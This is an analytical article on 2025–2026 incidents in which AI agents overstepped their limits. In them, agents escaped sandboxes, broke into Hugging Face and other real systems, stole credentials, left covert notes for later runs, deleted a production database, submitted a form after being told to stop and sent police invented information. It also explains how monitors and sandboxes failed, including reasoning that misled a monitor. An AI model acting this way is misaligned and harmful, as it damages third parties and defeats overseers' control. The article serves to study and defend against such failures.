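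## What agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about each layer

Benchmarks usually test safeguards that are switched on and set up correctly, but the most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened in tests where developers had deliberately removed several safeguards. Developers do this when they measure hacking skill, because they can't measure it in a model that refuses to attack. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a fully protected product fails, but good evidence of how well the remaining safeguards work without the others.

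| Incident | Training | Runtime policy layer | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Had rewarded similar shortcuts | Production safeguards off | Sandbox and network limits on, then overcome |
| Anthropic's four evaluation incidents | On, but failed | Classifiers and monitoring off | Misconfigured, with the internet left open |
| AISI's live-internet runs | On, but failed | Cyber safeguards off | Internet deliberately on, sandbox held |
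| Deleted production database | Model broke a clear instruction | Nothing blocked the deletion | Agent's access allowed the deletion |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 workers of Hugging Face's dataset service, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

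The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal package service. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. OpenAI's outbound network rules stopped one agent after it had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then got past the rules through the package service. The rules still worked after the isolation failed, but they depended on a service that the agent could attack.

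In May, agents began using the same service to leave notes for one another across runs that should have been separate. They didn't need a software flaw, because the shared credentials OpenAI had given them allowed it. Read-only access would probably have prevented this, although the agents found another way to leave notes after OpenAI restricted the service in July. One agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found in a public dataset, so agents in later runs could use them too.

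OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the package service, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and began containment on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended and about eight weeks after the first sighting.

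The monitoring thus produced useful alerts, but the people who received them didn't understand what the agents were doing. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) also criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the service without patching a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel.

Training had made the models more likely to behave this way. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

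Impossible tasks added to the problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. Both patterns suggest that an operator should give an agent a clear way to report failure and limit how long it can keep trying.

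### OpenAI's tests with production safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with a production harness and system prompt, which encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, the production setup could reduce the rate of these attacks more than 100-fold.

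The effect is large, but OpenAI measured it itself after the incident, on a test designed with that incident in mind. The report says the rate "can" fall by this much, which may describe the best result rather than the average. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects, and the report calls the harness ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. If the prompt caused most of the improvement, the effect depends on how reliably the model follows instructions, and it could shrink with a different model or a longer task.

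A 100-fold reduction can also leave a substantial risk when many agents run at once. OpenAI gives only the ratio, but if 20% of runs attacked outside infrastructure with the research prompt, 0.2% would do so with the production setup. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack in 1,000 production runs would then be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The July agents shared credentials and methods, so one success could help many others.

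OpenAI also ran auto-review on recorded runs from the incident, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. However, a recording can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. In live use, auto-review could also miss some steps that it flagged in the replay, because it reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and a call to an approved package service might not count as one.

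According to OpenAI, its production cyber classifiers would also have flagged the models' ExploitGym output as unsafe. But the evaluation asks for working attacks, so the classifiers would presumably flag even an agent that stayed on its assigned target. The result suggests that a customer would have trouble running such a task, but it doesn't show that the classifiers can tell when an agent oversteps its limits.

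### Anthropic's four evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases found among 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding any others of similar severity.

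All four cases involved capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which a model tries to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. The prompts also set no limits on which systems Claude could search. As is normal for these tests, Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released models, but the models still had their safety training.

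Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python package site PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to enter more of that company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

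A harness with a working stop command might have prevented the January case. Hardly anyone was monitoring the others. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The earliest of the first three intrusions dated from April.

On August 31, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It said it should also have set explicit limits in the prompt, verified that the sandbox was sealed and monitored runs in real time. Safety training was nominally a second layer, but it didn't keep any of the four models from breaking into real systems.

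In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the security company Sophos draws on these cases to advise operators to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their containment prevents it. This is sensible because telling an agent that it is offline does not disconnect it.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information, and their written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing, and for recklessness, which is continuing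 to pursue a task even when that could cause harm.

To test this, Anthropic restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs of a real network made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, given single tool results without the rest of the run, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. This suggests the model could recognise the evidence but discounted it while working on the task.

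The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of scope might have protected the real company. The research model continued the attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been partly luck.

Anthropic also found that it had weakened Mythos 5's training without realising how much this mattered. It had trained two versions of the model. Training for the first included early forms of exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it more usable and it scored only slightly worse in alignment tests. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

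In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the final Mythos 5. The scale has ten points, and lower is better. The test used only 12 simulated scenarios, but the result supports Anthropic's view that the choice contributed to the model's behaviour.

Newer models did better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. An automated auditor in the simulation tried to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

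### Replaying Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic also ran several of its safeguards on recordings of the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three almost immediately, largely because the prompts openly described an attack exercise. This result has the same limitation as OpenAI's classifier result. Even when the classifiers judged only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each recording, including many before the model reached the internet.

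Auto mode, the Claude Code classifier described earlier, and an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, gave less uniform results.

| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident after the model described the harm |

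Auto mode hands control to the user after three blocks in a row. If it blocks each action independently with probability p, the expected number of actions before the handover is (1 − p³) / ((1 − p)p³). That gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5 (p = 66%), 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model (p = 7%). Auto mode also has a limit of 20 blocks in a session, which would stop the research model after about 290 actions on average. Real blocks aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a 66% block rate can stop a long attack while a 7% rate may allow plenty of time for damage.

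Anthropic suggests the rate was low because the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise and auto mode's instructions tell it not to block intended exercise activity. In limited reruns, the research model rarely continued its attack after a block, whereas Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again.

The monitor's results show that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. For the research model, removing the reasoning would probably have made detection worse, because the monitor caught that incident only after the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. An operator could have one monitor read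 the reasoning and another judge the actions alone, but this would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

### Live internet access and the September pause

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a case in which its researchers had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge and turned off the agents' cyber safeguards. Scientific American reports that agents based on models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions online, and that most of the behaviour came from Mythos 5. The actions were real, unlike those in AISI's simulated supply-chain test of Astra.

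eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that, according to AISI, Mythos 5 didn't escape its sandbox and caused no real-world harm that the institute could find. The sandbox worked as intended, but it couldn't enforce a limit on online conduct that its network settings didn't express. With the classifiers off, that limit depended on the models' training and instructions, which failed.

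In the September case mentioned earlier, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot from a training sandbox. The infrastructure layer had failed again, this time at a network filter, about two months after the Hugging Face attack. Green reports that OpenAI responded by pausing further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes a wider pause that also covered evaluations and tool use by the company's most capable models.

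A pause removes the risk from the affected runs while it lasts, but it also stops the work that the safeguards were supposed to make possible. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported at the start of September that both companies were pausing some training and slowing some releases, but not stopping development.

### Ordinary tasks with real consequences

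In Baracaldo's example of the deleted production database, the model disobeyed a clear instruction, no check in the harness blocked the command, and the agent's access was broad enough for the command to succeed. The incident involved no hacking challenge or escape. A read-only database account would have prevented the deletion even if the model had behaved the same way.

Restricting network access might not have helped, because the agent may have needed to reach the database for its work. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, makes a similar point about a gym reservation agent. The agent's permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox can block access to a resource, but if the agent needs that access, the service's own permissions have to limit what it can do there.

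In October, Anthropic reported further cases from its evaluations and internal use, some of them on US government websites. It considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* gives examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. In another run, a model sent the police a tip with invented information, and the website flagged the tip as spam. Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's scientific tool, found a flaw in a script and used the flaw to run commands on the server.

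These cases are closer to everyday work than a capture-the-flag exercise. The Haiku case also shows why it is risky to rely on an instruction when the harness could enforce the limit. A browsing tool that let the agent fill in forms but required a person to submit them would have stopped the agent from sending that one.

Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to cybersecurity, until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this restriction. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline, dropped others, and updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In tests, the updated tools blocked all of the reported cases, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show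 how well the tools would handle new ones.

### Whether a better sandbox would have been enough

The chief executive of Coder, writing in TechRadar, argues that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He points out that the network boundary depended on a single proxy, and a flaw in it gave agents a way out. Coder sells software to companies that run development environments, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but Anthropic's four incidents support it. Anthropic believes none would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

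The best reply is that OpenAI's environment was meant to be closed and failed anyway. Its agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, and one also took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. An agent that does useful work needs some connection to other software, and each connection may have flaws that a more capable model can find. Blaming bad configuration also risks circular reasoning, because people can call any sandbox badly configured after it fails.

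Green describes another limit of sandboxing in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that replacing the cache with email, Slack or shared documents would create the conditions for a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one system to the next. Each agent's sandbox could work correctly while the agent passed on harmful text through a channel it was allowed to use. Green also suspects that the known incidents may be only a small part of what has happened.

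OpenAI could have closed that channel by giving each run its own package cache. An email assistant can't be isolated in this way, because its job is to exchange text with other people and their agents. Its operator can still limit what it does after reading a message, for instance by requiring approval before it contacts anyone new, but the model will sometimes have to decide whether to follow instructions in a message.

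Anthropic argues that Claude should behave appropriately when the other layers fail. The argument is persuasive for harms that happen inside permitted channels, but the incidents are also the strongest evidence against relying on training. Mythos 5 passed Anthropic's pre-release checks with no sign of misconduct this severe, and the company had chosen the less carefully trained version because the difference looked small. An engineer can test before a run whether a sandbox can reach the internet, but there is no comparably direct test of whether a model will respect a boundary 20 hours into an impossible task.

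Anthropic doesn't claim that training is enough either, so the disagreement is mainly about priorities. The evidence favours fixing the infrastructure first when an agent can work without a network connection. Sealing the test environments would have prevented all four Anthropic incidents, whatever the models decided. For agents that must use shared or public services, better isolation leaves fewer decisions to the model, and training matters for those that remain.

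Both sides can also underrate a fast response. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's production systems by July 11. An automatic stop triggered by unexpected internet access could have ended the runs before the agents got into Hugging Face, even with the same models and flawed package service.

### From evaluations to products

The findings about training apply most directly to products. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 had their usual safety training during the tests, so a customer's agent has the same tendencies. The rates of harm apply less directly, because products normally add classifiers, fuller system prompts and sometimes a reviewer, and few users ask for an attack. OpenAI also gave some of its agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and the research model that drove most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to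 release.

Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for the most severe actions, such as publishing malicious software, but is less convincing for smaller violations. Anthropic tested its models on simulated software, data and operations tasks that tempted them to cross a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 made a concrete attempt in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. The rates depend heavily on how Anthropic built the scenarios, but the tasks weren't hacking exercises.

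OpenAI's problems also began with ordinary work. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open, so it tried to break into the package service to get them. Customers' agents will often encounter dead links, missing passwords or files somebody forgot to share, and they may respond similarly if their training has rewarded persistence.

How much protection a customer gets depends on which parts of the product it uses. OpenAI's 100-fold comparison was between a generic research prompt and its production harness and prompt. A company that uses the model through an API and writes a short prompt for its own harness may be closer to the research setup. It may still have OpenAI's cyber classifiers, but OpenAI only recommends auto-review to Codex customers, and the company would have to add a similar check itself.
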